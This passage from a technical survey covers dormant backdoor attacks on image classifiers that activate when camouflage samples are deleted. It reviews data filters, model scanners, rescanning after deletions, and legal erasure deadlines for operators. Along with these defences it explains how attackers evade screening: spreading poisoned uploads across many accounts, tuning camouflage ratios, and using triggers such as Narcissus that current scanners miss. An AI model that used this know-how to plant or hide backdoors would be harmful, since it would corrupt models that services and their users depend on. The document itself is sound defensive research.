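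Some clean pictures are as easy to learn as backdoor samples, so no fixed loss threshold separates the two groups exactly. To work around this, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) first strengthens the backdoor. It retrains a model on the half of the data with the lowest loss, where backdoor samples are more common, and trains it to unlearn the other half. The resulting model has learned the backdoor thoroughly enough to serve as a reference for finding the backdoor samples. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) lists other successors to ABL, including ASD, which adjusts the split between clean and suspicious data during training, and PIPD, which gradually reduces false alarms.

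All of these methods could have trouble with a dormant backdoor. A frog with a checkerboard and the label "airplane" contradicts the camouflage samples, which are frogs with checkerboards and correct labels. The model may learn such a picture late, as an exception, and its loss would then still be high when ABL selects low-loss examples. An operator who stores the loss of every example can inspect both ends of the ranking. The high end will also contain ordinary labelling mistakes, so it is useful for the label check too.

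D-BR measures how much a picture's features change when the picture changes slightly. Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, observed that the features of triggered pictures are more sensitive to such transformations than those of clean ones. With $R(x)$ as the feature vector of picture $x$ and $\rho(x)$ as, say, a slightly rotated copy, the score can be written as

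$$s(x) = \lVert R(x) - R(\rho(x)) \rVert^2.$$

Rotation disturbs the checkerboard, so a model that relied on it now has to use the frog. According to BackdoorBench's *defense.d br*, a documentation page for a public test suite, the method sorts the training data into clean, poisoned and uncertain examples before unlearning and relearning. Camouflage should weaken the signal from rotation because it makes the model rely less on the checkerboard.

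In confusion training, which Qi, Xie and colleagues published in 2023, the operator adds trusted pictures with deliberately wrong labels to the contributed data and keeps changing those labels. This makes it hard for the model to learn what frogs and airplanes look like, but it can still learn that a checkerboard means "airplane". Contributed pictures whose labels the model still predicts are therefore suspicious. The method needs a set of trusted pictures, and it works best when the trigger consistently predicts the label, a consistency that camouflage samples prevent.

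### Filters that compare contributions with trusted data

SCAn, the filter that Tang and colleagues designed against source-specific backdoors, treats each picture's feature vector as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose. It assumes that variation follows the same distribution in every class, so it estimates that distribution from the whole collection. It then tests whether the pictures under each label fit better as one group or as two. A class is suspicious if splitting it in two improves the fit much more than splitting the other classes does.

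ASSET, from 2023, trains a detector to have a low loss on trusted data and a high loss on contributed data. These goals largely cancel out for clean contributions, which resemble the trusted data. Backdoor samples have no counterpart in the trusted data, so their loss should stay high. META-SIFT, published the same year, is meant for services that have no trusted data. It tries to select a small clean subset of the contributed data, which another filter can then use as a reference to screen the rest. Any backdoor sample selected by mistake would become part of that reference.

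*SCR* compares each picture with trusted pictures that resemble it. Suppose a contributor uploads an airplane on a runway. SCR combines the features $h_j^r$ of trusted airplanes in whatever proportions best reproduce this one, and keeps what remains:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j^r, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

An unusual but clean picture of an airplane can also leave a large remainder, so SCR doesn't treat the size of the remainder alone as suspicious. It looks for a class in which many remainders point in the same direction, as they should if the pictures share a trigger. It then flags the pictures in that class that lie far enough in that direction, using a threshold based on the trusted pictures.

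Changing either part made SCR less accurate. When the researchers replaced the individual combinations with one average per class, SCR caught fewer backdoor samples: 90.5% instead of 99.7% on CIFAR-10, and 44.4% instead of 99.8% on Tiny ImageNet. Without the step that singles out suspicious classes, it wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean pictures.

The requirements of these filters differ enough to decide which ones a service can use.

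| Filter | Trusted clean pictures | Main signal | What the operator must choose or assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECTRE | No | Unusual direction after rescaling | Number of backdoor samples |
| ABL | No | Loss that falls early | Share of data to isolate |
| D-BR | No | Features that change under small transformations | Cut-offs for clean and poisoned examples |
| SCAn | Yes | Two groups under one label | Classes share the same kind of variation |
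| Confusion training | Yes | Labels the model can learn despite interference | Trigger predicts the label consistently |
| ASSET | Yes | High loss despite similarity to trusted data elsewhere | Trusted data resemble honest contributions |
| META-SIFT | No, it tries to produce them | Examples consistent with a clean subset | Size of the subset |
| SCR | Yes, about 30 per class | Shared shift away from trusted pictures | One target class |

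A reference set with 30 pictures per class needs 300 pictures for the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 6,000 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. The pictures should come from outside the contribution channel but look like honest uploads. For example, studio photographs would be a poor reference for pictures taken on phones.

### Results on active backdoors

*SCR* compares nine filters on attacks that include the three described earlier that use cover samples. The table gives the share of backdoor samples each filter caught on CIFAR-10, then the share of clean pictures it wrongly flagged. The filter AGPD (2025) uses the geometry of training gradients, and PSBD (2025) measures how predictions change when parts of the network are randomly switched off.

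| Attack | SPECTRE | SCAn | Confusion training | PSBD | AGPD | SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, no cover samples | 94.8 / 0.05 | Missed the class | 95.2 / 4.0 | 100 / 11.3 | 70.8 / 0 | 98.2 / 1.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 83.4 / 0.2 | Missed the class | 0 / 5.6 | 90.4 / 21.5 | 97.0 / 0.2 | 98.6 / 3.6 |
| TaCT | 91.8 / 0.2 | Missed the class | 82.7 / 5.0 | 98.2 / 17.1 | 95.2 / 0 | 99.8 / 5.9 |
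| WaNet with cover samples | 53.6 / 2.4 | 90.0 / 0 | 96.8 / 3.2 | 99.0 / 22.7 | 99.2 / 0.03 | 99.9 / 1.4 |

The researchers gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of backdoor samples, information no real operator has. It did much better against Adaptive-Blend here than in tests by Qi and colleagues, where it removed 6.9% of the backdoor samples. Those tests used 150 backdoor samples, compared with 500 here, and Qi and colleagues had already seen that larger attacks are easier to find.

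SCAn's failure against TaCT is more surprising, because Tang and colleagues reported almost no errors against the same attack with the same proportions of backdoor and cover samples on CIFAR-10. A trusted set of only 30 pictures per class may be part of the reason. An operator can't assume that a filter will work on a known attack just because the filter's inventors tested it on that attack.

AGPD caught none of the backdoor samples in three of the four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10, despite its strong results in this table. Confusion training caught none of the Adaptive-Blend samples on CIFAR-10 but 98.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Only SCR caught at least 98% of backdoor samples in every test. SCR's inventors ran these tests, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

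Retraining on CIFAR-10 after SCR's removals lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) to 0.54%. Accuracy stayed at 94.61%, compared with 94.97% for a model trained on untampered data. Removing the same number of random pictures from each class left the ASR at 93.56%. SCR removed nothing from collections without backdoor samples.

SCR's false alarms, however, affect one group of contributors. Its false-alarm rate of 5.9% against TaCT means about 2,900 clean pictures were flagged. If SCR flagged only the target class, it would have removed more than half of the genuine airplanes. SCR also relies on one class standing out, so an attacker who targets several classes might weaken it. Extending the method to several targets is future work, according to the paper.

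Other recent filters try to avoid weaknesses common to these methods. *GradSentry* (2026), designed for language-model training, scores each example by the gradient it produces in the output layer. It argues that filters which compare examples with one another need enough data and work less well when backdoor samples are rare. *RPP* (2026) claims to detect backdoor samples with a formal guarantee even when some classes are much larger than others, as is common in user uploads. Such a guarantee holds only under its stated assumptions about the attack.

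The main results for SCR do not apply directly to dormant backdoors, because they cover only attacks with an attack success rate above 80%. A dormant backdoor keeps that rate low in the model that the filter examines.

### Results on a dormant backdoor

Huang and colleagues tested three filters, SPECTRE, ABL and D-BR, on the UBA-Inf attack with a patch trigger. SPECTRE and ABL each found only about 10% of the backdoor samples. D-BR did best on traffic signs, where it found about 30%. They report that the filters caught more of the attacker's samples in BAMU, their version of the earlier BAU attack.

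The comparison with a plain patch attack is less clear because the text and the chart seem to disagree. The text seems to report that SPECTRE caught about half of the plain backdoor samples, and that ABL and D-BR caught nearly all of them. The CIFAR-10 chart appears to show 388 caught by SPECTRE, 382 by ABL and 524 by D-BR. If the plain attack also used 600 backdoor samples, those counts are 65%, 64% and 87%, so "nearly all" is doubtful for ABL. Under either set of figures, camouflage clearly made the samples harder to find.

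A catch rate of 10% may also be no better than guessing. Huang and colleagues set ABL to isolate 10% of the training data, and a random 10% would on average contain 10% of the backdoor samples. The same could be true of SPECTRE. If the researchers set its expected number of backdoor samples to 600, it removed 900 of the roughly 5,600 pictures labelled as the target class, and a random 900 would have included about 16% of the backdoor samples.

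Filtering the data with SPECTRE or D-BR did little to stop the camouflaged backdoor attack. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time before the camouflage samples were deleted and more than 85% of the time afterward.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a filter that is somewhat better than guessing flags many pictures, most of them honest. Suppose a set of 50,000 pictures includes 600 backdoor samples and 200 camouflage samples from an attacker. A filter that flags 10% of the attacker's pictures and 5% of the honest ones would give the operator 80 of the attacker's pictures mixed with 2,460 honest ones. The 10% is close to the UBA-Inf results, while the 5% is an assumption.

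| | Pictures | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor samples | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Camouflage samples | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| Honest pictures | 49,200 | 2,460 | 46,740 |
| Total | 50,000 | 2,540 | 47,460 |

Of the 2,540 flagged pictures, 80 come from the attacker, or about one in 32. If the operator deletes all the flagged pictures, 540 backdoor samples and 180 camouflage samples remain, still in a three-to-one ratio. The backdoor would probably stay dormant until a deletion request removed the camouflage samples, and then work almost as well as it would have without the screening.

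The operator also can't tell from the length of the list whether there was an attack, because the filter would flag about 2,500 of the 50,000 pictures even if they all came from honest contributors.

In general, if the attacker supplies a share $\pi$ of the data, and the filter flags a share $t$ of his pictures and $f$ of the honest ones, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

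When $\pi$ is small, even a low false-alarm rate $f$ can make a large share of the alarms false. SCR caught 98.2% of the patch attack's 500 backdoor samples and wrongly flagged 1.02% of clean pictures. That is about 491 correct alarms and 505 false ones, so about half of the flagged pictures were clean. A reviewer can still check a list of about a thousand pictures, and this one contains nearly all the backdoor samples.

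### Adding up scores for each account

Each of an attacker's pictures may look only slightly suspicious, but the operator gets stronger evidence by combining the scores of all the pictures from one contributor. Huang and colleagues scored pictures individually and did not test this, so the figures below are calculated from assumed rates.

The closest related work is on federated training. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses a filter, such as SPECTRE, to separate malicious participants from benign ones. In each round, the defense trains a second model from scratch on data from the participants classified as benign, and stops early to limit what the model can learn from any remaining backdoor samples. This screens each contributor as a whole, but the paper does not test it against camouflage samples.

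Take the filter from the previous example. An honest account with $n$ pictures receives about $0.05n$ alarms, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times n}$ if the alarms are independent. An attacker's account receives about $0.10n$. The gap in standard deviations is

$$z = \frac{(0.10 - 0.05)\,n}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 \times n}} \approx 0.23\sqrt{n}.$$

An attacker who splits his 800 pictures among more accounts therefore makes each account look more normal, and using four times as many accounts halves the gap. The last column shows the same calculation for a label check that flags 90% of false labels and 5% of correct ones, when every account has three backdoor samples for each camouflage sample.

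| Attacker's accounts | Pictures in each | Filter alarms, attacker and honest account | Gap in standard deviations | Disputed labels, attacker and honest account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 80 and 40 | 6.5 | 550 and 40 |
| 8 | 100 | 10 and 5 | 2.3 | 69 and 5 |
| 40 | 20 | 2 and 1 | 1.0 | 14 and 1 |
| 160 | 5 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.4 and 0.25 |

An attacker who uploaded 800 pictures from a single account would be obvious, but the weak filter is almost useless if the pictures are split across 40 accounts of 20 each. Suppose honest contributors also upload 20 pictures each, giving 2,460 honest accounts, and the operator reviews every account with at least five alarms. On average, the operator would review fewer than two of the attacker's 40 accounts and about six honest ones.

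The label check still works at that size. With the same threshold of five, it flags essentially all 40 of the attacker's accounts and again about six honest ones. Pooling therefore helps most when the signal is already strong for single pictures. It can't help a filter that does no better than guessing, because the attacker's accounts then get as many alarms as everyone else's.

Real accounts will probably vary more than this calculation predicts. One honest person may label every seaplane as a ship, and another may have a scratched lens that triggers the filter in every picture. The operator should therefore set the threshold from the spread among long-standing accounts. The attacker can also submit backdoor and camouflage samples from separate accounts. The camouflage accounts would then pass the label check, since all their labels are correct.

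Linking accounts can restore some of the lost evidence. If registration times or payment details tie the 40 accounts together, their combined score is again 6.5 standard deviations above normal. But operators who try many groupings will find some that look suspicious by chance, so they should decide which links to use before looking at the scores.

### The same pattern under conflicting labels

Camouflage puts the same trigger in pictures with several different labels, many of them wrong. An operator can look for this by searching for pictures that share a pattern and checking the labels within each group. Splitting the uploads over more accounts doesn't weaken this search, which doesn't depend on who sent the pictures. Huang and colleagues did not try this approach either.

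Camouflage is simplest to screen for when it is a near copy of a backdoor sample. Alam and colleagues make ReVeil's camouflage by adding random noise to backdoor samples. If the attacker uploads both versions, the collection contains a photograph of a frog with a checkerboard, labelled "airplane", and a noisier copy labelled "frog". A fingerprint that tolerates noise would match the two, and the match would be suspicious because honest users rarely upload the same picture under different labels. The attacker can avoid this match by using different photographs for the two sets, if he has enough.

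The attacker has to repeat a fixed patch, so the operator can compare small regions at the same position across all pictures, ignoring plain areas such as sky. UBA-Inf slightly alters the pixels of its camouflage samples, so the comparison has to allow for small differences. In the running example, the search should return a group of about 800 pictures with the same corner.

Such a group may be innocent. A plane-spotting club might put its logo on every photograph, most of which would show airplanes. But the labels would be correct, so a label check would flag only about 5% of them. In the attacker's group, it would flag about 550 of 800, or 69%. A shared pattern combined with many flagged labels is much stronger evidence of an attack than either alone.

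This search works poorly when the trigger has no fixed shape. WaNet's warping and a pattern blended across the whole image don't give the search a distinct region to match. Zhao and colleagues generate a different trigger for each picture and smooth it to avoid sharp details. The pictures are also correctly labeled, so both halves of the check would probably fail. A filter like SCR, which detected ordinary clean-label attacks well, is more promising here, but it shouldn't be relied on until someone has tested it on a dormant backdoor.

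### Holding back suspicious contributions

When an account or a pattern group looks suspicious, the operator should hold back all of its pictures, including those that passed every check. Deleting only the flagged pictures leaves the rest of the attack in place, as the base-rate example shows. Quarantine also harms honest users less than deletion, because the operator can release their pictures into a later batch after a review.

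Holding back data can activate a backdoor that would otherwise stay dormant. Suppose an attacker uploads 600 backdoor samples through 30 accounts and 200 camouflage samples through ten others. If the operator holds back only the data from those ten accounts, the model trains on the backdoor samples without the camouflage, and the backdoor becomes active. The attacker had planned to get the same result by requesting deletion of the camouflage samples.

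Removing camouflage samples before release can help the operator, because the backdoor samples left behind form an ordinary patch attack, which most filters find more easily. The operator should therefore train a new screening model after every large quarantine, then rerun the filter and recompute the account totals. If removing certain accounts makes some pictures' scores rise sharply, the operator should closely examine both the pictures and those accounts.

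## Testing the model before release and after deletions

A model scanner examines a trained model for signs of a backdoor, so it may catch an attack that got past the data filters. Most scanners look for the trigger's effect on the model's answers. Camouflage samples weaken that effect until the attacker has them deleted, so a scanner that finds nothing before release may find the backdoor after the model is retrained without them.

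### Searching for a shortcut into one class

Alam et al. and Huang et al. both tested their attacks against Neural Cleanse, a 2019 scanner that looks for the shortcut an active backdoor creates. A clean model labels a frog as an airplane only after much of the picture is changed, but a backdoored model does so when just the checkerboard is added in the corner.

For each class $t$, the scanner takes some clean pictures $x$ and searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that together move all of them into that class. The mask sets how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel:

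$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_x \ell\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\, t\big) + \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term falls as more pictures end up in class $t$, and the second keeps the mask small. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The search gives one mask size $s_t = \lVert m\rVert_1$ per class, which the scanner turns into an anomaly index:

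$$a_t = \frac{s_t - \text{median}(s)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median, and the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A class is suspicious if its mask is smaller than the median by more than twice the denominator.

Suppose the masks for nine classes have sizes 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 73, and the mask for "airplane" has size 9. The median is 61, the MAD is 5.5, and the index for "airplane" is −6.4. Then suppose camouflage samples make the checkerboard work on only a fifth of pictures. The search has to add other changes to get the rest classified as "airplane", and the mask grows to, say, 48. It is still the smallest of the ten, but its index is only −1.6, and the scanner would raise an alarm only for a size below about 45.

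Huang and colleagues report the index with this sign and so set the alarm level at −2, while Alam and colleagues report it as a positive number and set the level at 2.

Huang and colleagues also used two scanners from 2022 that depend on the same shortcut as Neural Cleanse. Pixel-Backdoor runs a similar search but changes pixels individually instead of through a mask. AEVA needs only the model's answers to queries, and looks for unusually sharp peaks in the changes that move pictures into a class.

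### Checking individual pictures

STRIP, also from 2019, blends a picture with several clean ones and measures the model's uncertainty about each blend as entropy, $H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. If the backdoor is active, the model labels a frog with a checkerboard "airplane" whatever picture the scanner blends into it. A prediction of 99% "airplane" and 1% "frog" has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If the backdoor is dormant, a blend of that frog with a ship might get 60% "frog" and 40% "ship", or 0.97 bits, which is what an ordinary blend would produce.

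Beatrix (2023) learns which features normally occur together in clean pictures of each class, then tests whether other pictures in that class deviate from this pattern. A frog that the model classifies as an airplane because of a checkerboard should have an odd combination of features for an airplane. When the backdoor is dormant, the model mostly classifies the same picture as a frog, and the picture's features look much like those of other frogs.

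Both methods need pictures that contain the trigger. *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study of a newer scanner, classes them as sample detectors, which check training data or users' queries. Before release, the operator can run them on the contributed pictures, which include any backdoor samples. After release, the operator can run them on incoming queries, because the attacker has to send pictures with the trigger to use the backdoor. But according to *TED++* (2025), methods such as STRIP are increasingly insufficient against newer attacks.

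### Scans before deletion

Alam and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, Beatrix and STRIP on models with different amounts of camouflage. These are their results for the patch trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Scanner | Alarm level | One camouflage sample per backdoor sample | More camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 2 or above | 2.12 | 1.77 (three per backdoor sample) |
| Beatrix | 7.38 or above | 31.76 | 7.01 (four per backdoor sample) |
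| STRIP | Above 0 | 0.024 | −0.017 (three per backdoor sample) |

On the other three image collections, the patch also got past all three scanners with two to four camouflage samples per backdoor sample, fewer than the five that the main ReVeil attack uses.

The third column includes camouflage, so it doesn't show how the scanners score an ordinary patch attack. At that ratio the trigger still worked on most pictures, but Neural Cleanse's score was barely enough to raise an alarm. Beatrix detected the backdoor by a much larger margin and missed it only when more camouflage was added. Its score was then 7.01, an average over five training runs that is close to the alarm level, so some of the five models may have set off the alarm.

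Huang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on models trained with 25 combinations of backdoor and camouflage samples, and it detected the backdoor in two. Both had 1,000 backdoor samples, one with 200 camouflage samples and the other with 400. The model with 400 camouflage samples had an index of −2.21 and an attack success rate (ASR) of 19.01%. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in a model with 800 backdoor samples and 200 camouflage samples, which had a higher ASR of 28.95% but an index of −1.19. No ASR threshold therefore separates the models it detected from those it missed.

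The index also varies a lot between models with a weak backdoor, ranging from −1.92 to 0.08 among the combinations with an ASR below 10%. An operator who lowers the alarm level to catch dormant backdoors can therefore expect more false alarms on clean models. A change of one or two units between successive versions of a model is also weak evidence of an attack.

### Scans after deletion

Huang and colleagues repeated the scans on CIFAR-10 after deleting the camouflage samples. The table gives the target class's score, and a score below −2 triggers an alarm. PUMA and GBU are the two approximate unlearning methods from the earlier experiments.

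| Scanner | Ordinary patch attack | UBA-Inf with a patch, before deletion | After full retraining | After PUMA or GBU | UBA-Inf with Narcissus, after any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | −4.82 | −0.75 | −4.82 | About −4 to −5 | −0.15 or higher |
| Pixel-Backdoor | −4.22 | −0.21 | −4.22 | −1.7 or higher | −0.67 or higher |
| AEVA | −3.22 | Above 0 | −3.22 | −1.5 or higher | −0.36 or higher |

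Neural Cleanse clearly detects the patch once the camouflage samples are unlearned, whichever unlearning method the service uses. This is the strongest reason to scan again after deletions. A service that scans only before release would have passed this model and kept serving it after the deletions activated its backdoor.

The scanners Pixel-Backdoor and AEVA found the backdoor after full retraining but missed it after approximate unlearning, although the attack success rate was above 80%. A scanner that finds ordinary backdoors may therefore miss one activated by approximate unlearning.

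The scores after full retraining match those of the ordinary patch attack to two decimals for all three scanners. Two separately trained models would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so Huang and colleagues probably used the same model for both. That is reasonable because the training data are the same, but it means the retraining scores don't independently confirm the scores for the ordinary attack.

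According to the paper's text, all three scanners detected the ordinary patch. But in its chart, AEVA scored −1.35 on traffic signs and −1.9 on the reduced ImageNet for that attack, so it would have raised no alarm on either.

Alam and colleagues ran their scanners only before deletion, so their results are not evidence that ReVeil evades a scan afterward. Exact unlearning turns ReVeil with a patch trigger into an ordinary patch attack, so scanners that detect the ordinary attack should detect it too.

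### The Narcissus trigger

In Narcissus, a clean-label attack from 2023, the attacker uses a stand-in model to optimise a faint pattern that pushes pictures towards the inside of the target class, then adds it to correctly labelled pictures of that class. When Huang and colleagues combined Narcissus with UBA-Inf, none of the three scanners detected the backdoor after deletion, although the attack success rate was 96.29% after full retraining.

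One likely reason is that Neural Cleanse searches for a small mask, while the Narcissus pattern covers the whole image. The pattern also resembles the features the model has learned for airplanes, so the shortcut it creates may look like the ordinary boundary between two classes.

Huang and colleagues report the attack success rate of this combination only after deletion, so it is unclear how well camouflage suppresses a Narcissus trigger before deletion. Operators still have to plan for a backdoor that becomes active after deletion, because a second scan with these three tools would miss it.

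### Newer scanners

BARBIE does better against Narcissus. It works on the feature vectors in the middle of the network and measures how strongly one class dominates another. Let $v_b$ and $v_k$ be feature vectors for classes $b$ and $k$, and let $f_c$ be the layers that turn a feature vector into an answer. The relative competition score is the smallest share of $v_k$ that changes the answer from $b$ to $k$:

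$$\text{RCS}_{b\to k} = \min \beta \quad\text{such that}\quad f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b + \beta v_k\big) = k$$

A high score means class $b$ is hard to displace. In a first test on CIFAR-10, the average score for the target class of a patch attack was 0.65, compared with 0.44 to 0.52 in a clean model. Other attacks made scores unusually low. BARBIE constructs the feature vectors by optimisation, so it needs no pictures, but it needs a set of models known to be clean. It flags a new model if its scores fall outside the clean models' range.

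Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained 200 backdoored models for each attack and 200 clean ones on each image collection. The table shows the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 models each scanner detected, followed by its false-alarm rate. ABS is an older scanner that looks for neurons with abnormal effects on the output.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | STRIP, adapted to scan models | ABS | BARBIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
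| Patch | 8.2% / 5.3% | 97.9% / 4.5% | 98.9% / 4.1% | 100% / 3.7% |
| Patch that works on one source class | 16.7% / 5.3% | 6.0% / 6.4% | 8.4% / 4.2% | 92.8% / 3.7% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 11.2% / 5.6% | 97.3% / 4.7% | 95.8% / 3.4% | 100% / 3.7% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 16.0% / 5.0% | 1.0% / 6.4% | 87.4% / 3.5% | 100% / 3.7% |
| Narcissus | 5.8% / 4.5% | 93.3% / 5.0% | 97.9% / 4.9% | 96.8% / 3.7% |

Neural Cleanse did little better than chance here, even against the ordinary patch that it detected clearly in Huang and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different networks, and Zhang, Bai and colleagues replaced the usual alarm threshold with one chosen to keep false alarms below about 5%. They also scanned many models, while Huang and colleagues' scores appear to describe one model per setting. An operator should therefore plant a harmless test backdoor, with and without camouflage, in a private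 copy of the service's model and check whether the scanner finds it.

None of the 14 attacks in the BARBIE study was dormant or activated by deletion. BARBIE succeeded against Adaptive-Patch and Adaptive-Blend, which shows that it can work despite cover samples, but those backdoors are active. BARBIE measures how strongly a trigger affects the model's answers, and a dormant trigger has little effect, so BARBIE might well miss it.

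Detection is more likely to succeed after deletion and full retraining, because the model has then been trained on the same kind of data as one attacked with Narcissus alone. BARBIE detected 96.8% of such models. ABS did equally well on CIFAR-10 but detected only 4.9% of Narcissus models trained on handwritten digits, while BARBIE detected all of them.

Success against Narcissus may not carry over to other clean-label triggers. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that spreads a faint checkerboard over the whole picture. On CIFAR-10, 20 backdoor samples were enough for an ASR of up to 95.72%, and no tested defence consistently removed the backdoor without making the model substantially less useful. Removing a backdoor is a different task from detecting one, so an operator who relies on BARBIE should include this trigger among the test backdoors.

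### When to scan again

The safest rule is to scan every new version of the model before it goes live, whether it results from a deletion, a continual update or a quarantine. A safe number of deletions between scans is hard to choose. Deleting only 100 pictures was enough to activate the backdoor in BAU, so a service that scanned after every 500 deletions could serve an active backdoor for a long time. Backdoors also don't always stay weak until the last deletions. Huang and colleagues found that, with half the camouflage gone, UBA-Inf's attack success rate reached 58.76% on handwritten digits, compared with 32.81% on CIFAR-10.

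Huang and colleagues consider a scan after every deletion request far too slow, though they give no running times. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which means 10 searches for CIFAR-10 and 200 for the reduced ImageNet. BARBIE compares every ordered pair of classes, which means 90 pairs for CIFAR-10 and 1,806 for 43 types of traffic sign. The BARBIE scan itself is fast, since computing its scores took 1.5 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 93 seconds for the traffic signs.

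The larger burden of using BARBIE is obtaining clean reference models, of which Zhang, Bai and colleagues used 60 per image collection. These should not be trained on the contributed data, because they could then all contain the same backdoor. The researchers also tried reference models trained for another task, using pictures of clothing. With these, BARBIE detected an average of 78.7% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models, but only 64.6% of those backdoored with Narcissus.

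False alarms also add work, because the operator has to investigate each one before releasing the new version. At a false-alarm rate of 3.65%, weekly scans would produce about two false alarms a year and daily scans about 13, if the scans were independent.

Batching deletion requests reduces all this work. If 70 requests arrive in a week, the operator can process them together, scan the resulting model once and release one new version instead of 70. With full retraining, the final model has the same training data as it would after 70 separate deletions, so batching doesn't make the scan less effective. The old model should stay in service until the scan is complete, if the legal deadline for erasure allows.

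Approximate unlearning makes batching less predictable. Huang and colleagues deleted the 200 camouflage samples in batches that also contained honest pictures:

| Pictures in the batch | ASR after PUMA | ASR after GBU |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (camouflage only) | 80.44% | 83.60% |
| 1,000 | 74.83% | 67.71% |
| 5,000 | 67.13% | 19.71% |

The low ASR in the last row does not protect the model, because the backdoor samples are still in the training data. A scan at that point might find nothing, but the next full retraining would activate the backdoor. Accuracy on clean pictures also fell to 84.51%.

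Very small batches cause a different problem, because the backdoor can weaken and then strengthen again between versions. When Huang and colleagues used GBU to delete the camouflage 50 samples at a time, the ASR rose from 21.94% to 51.45%, fell to 17.15%, then rose to 24.4% and 76.99%. A scan of the version after the second or third deletion could have missed a backdoor that was much stronger after the first and fourth. This is another reason to release fewer versions and scan all of them.

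### Testing a suspected trigger directly

If data screening finds a group of pictures with the same pattern, the operator can skip the search for a trigger, paste the pattern onto test pictures, and count how many change to each class. This test takes seconds and can expose a backdoor that is still dormant. ReVeil's patch on CIFAR-10 would show up this way, because even before the camouflage samples are deleted, it moves far more pictures into the target class than ordinary mistakes do.

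The operator should also paste a harmless pattern of the same size for comparison, since covering part of a picture causes some mistakes by itself. A negative result does not show that the group is harmless. Before deletion, BAU's trigger worked so rarely that an operator could not use this test to distinguish its effects from ordinary mistakes. The operator can store the pattern and repeat the test on every new version, which takes much less work than a full scan.

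### Trial retraining without selected data

An operator could also look for a dormant backdoor by imitating the attacker's deletion on a private copy of the model. The operator would train the copy without some of the contributed data, then scan it for a backdoor that has become active. This method is still a proposal. Scans after real deletions suggest it could work, but those experiments removed exactly the camouflage pictures, and an operator would have to guess which pictures those are.

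Leaving out whole accounts and retraining often won't reveal a backdoor. If one account supplied both the backdoor samples and the camouflage, leaving it out removes both and produces a clean model. Leaving out a random half of all accounts removes about half of each kind, so the remaining camouflage still suppresses the remaining backdoor samples. If the attacker spread the camouflage over ten accounts, leaving out one of them removes too little camouflage to expose the backdoor. When Huang and colleagues deleted a tenth of the camouflage on CIFAR-10 and retrained, the attack success rate (ASR) was 18.31%, slightly lower than before the deletion.

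A better way to choose is by label. Backdoor samples all carry the label of the target class. Camouflage that carries the trigger has to come from other classes, because an airplane with a checkerboard and the label "airplane" would strengthen the backdoor. So for each class, the operator can train a copy of the model without the pictures that a suspicious group of accounts contributed to the other classes. In the CIFAR-10 example, the trial for "airplane" should activate the backdoor, because it keeps the 600 backdoor samples and drops the 200 camouflage samples.

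That takes ten training runs per group on CIFAR-10 and 200 on the reduced ImageNet. If the service keeps each account's data in one partition and the whole group falls into the same partition, each trial retrains only one sub-model. Approximate unlearning on a copy would take even less computation. Neural Cleanse detected the patch after both PUMA and GBU, and PUMA raised the ASR to 67.13% when the camouflage made up only 4% of the deleted pictures. The operator may therefore be able to include many honest pictures in a trial without hiding the effect, though Huang and colleagues did not scan the models from those mixed batches.

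A service with enough trusted data could run the same trials on all recent contributions, without first identifying a suspicious group. Each copy would train on the trusted data plus the recent pictures from one class. The added pictures would make the model more likely to choose that class, which could cause false alarms. The operator would therefore need to compare each copy with one that received the same number of trusted pictures instead.

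Trial retraining also has the weaknesses of the scanner used after it. With Neural Cleanse, it might expose a dormant patch but would probably miss Narcissus. BARBIE or ABS would be a better choice for Narcissus, provided the operator has first tested them on the service's own network.

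## Handling deletion requests from contributors

Trial retraining requires the operator to guess which pictures are camouflage. In a dormant attack, the contributor eventually identifies them by asking the service to delete them. The operator then has limited time to check the request and usually can't refuse it.

### Legal deadlines

Under Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have their personal data erased "without undue delay" on several grounds, such as withdrawing the consent on which the service relied. Article 12(3) gives the service one month to tell the person what it has done. The service can take two more months if the request is complex or there are many requests, but it must explain the delay within the first month. California gives businesses 45 days, which they can extend once by another 45.

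Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets a service refuse requests that are "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but the service must prove that they are. A suspicious score from a statistical test is unlikely to be enough by itself. The right to deletion covers only personal data, and a picture of a frog may not qualify once nothing links it to the person who uploaded it. While the picture is stored under that person's account, it is safer to assume that it does qualify.

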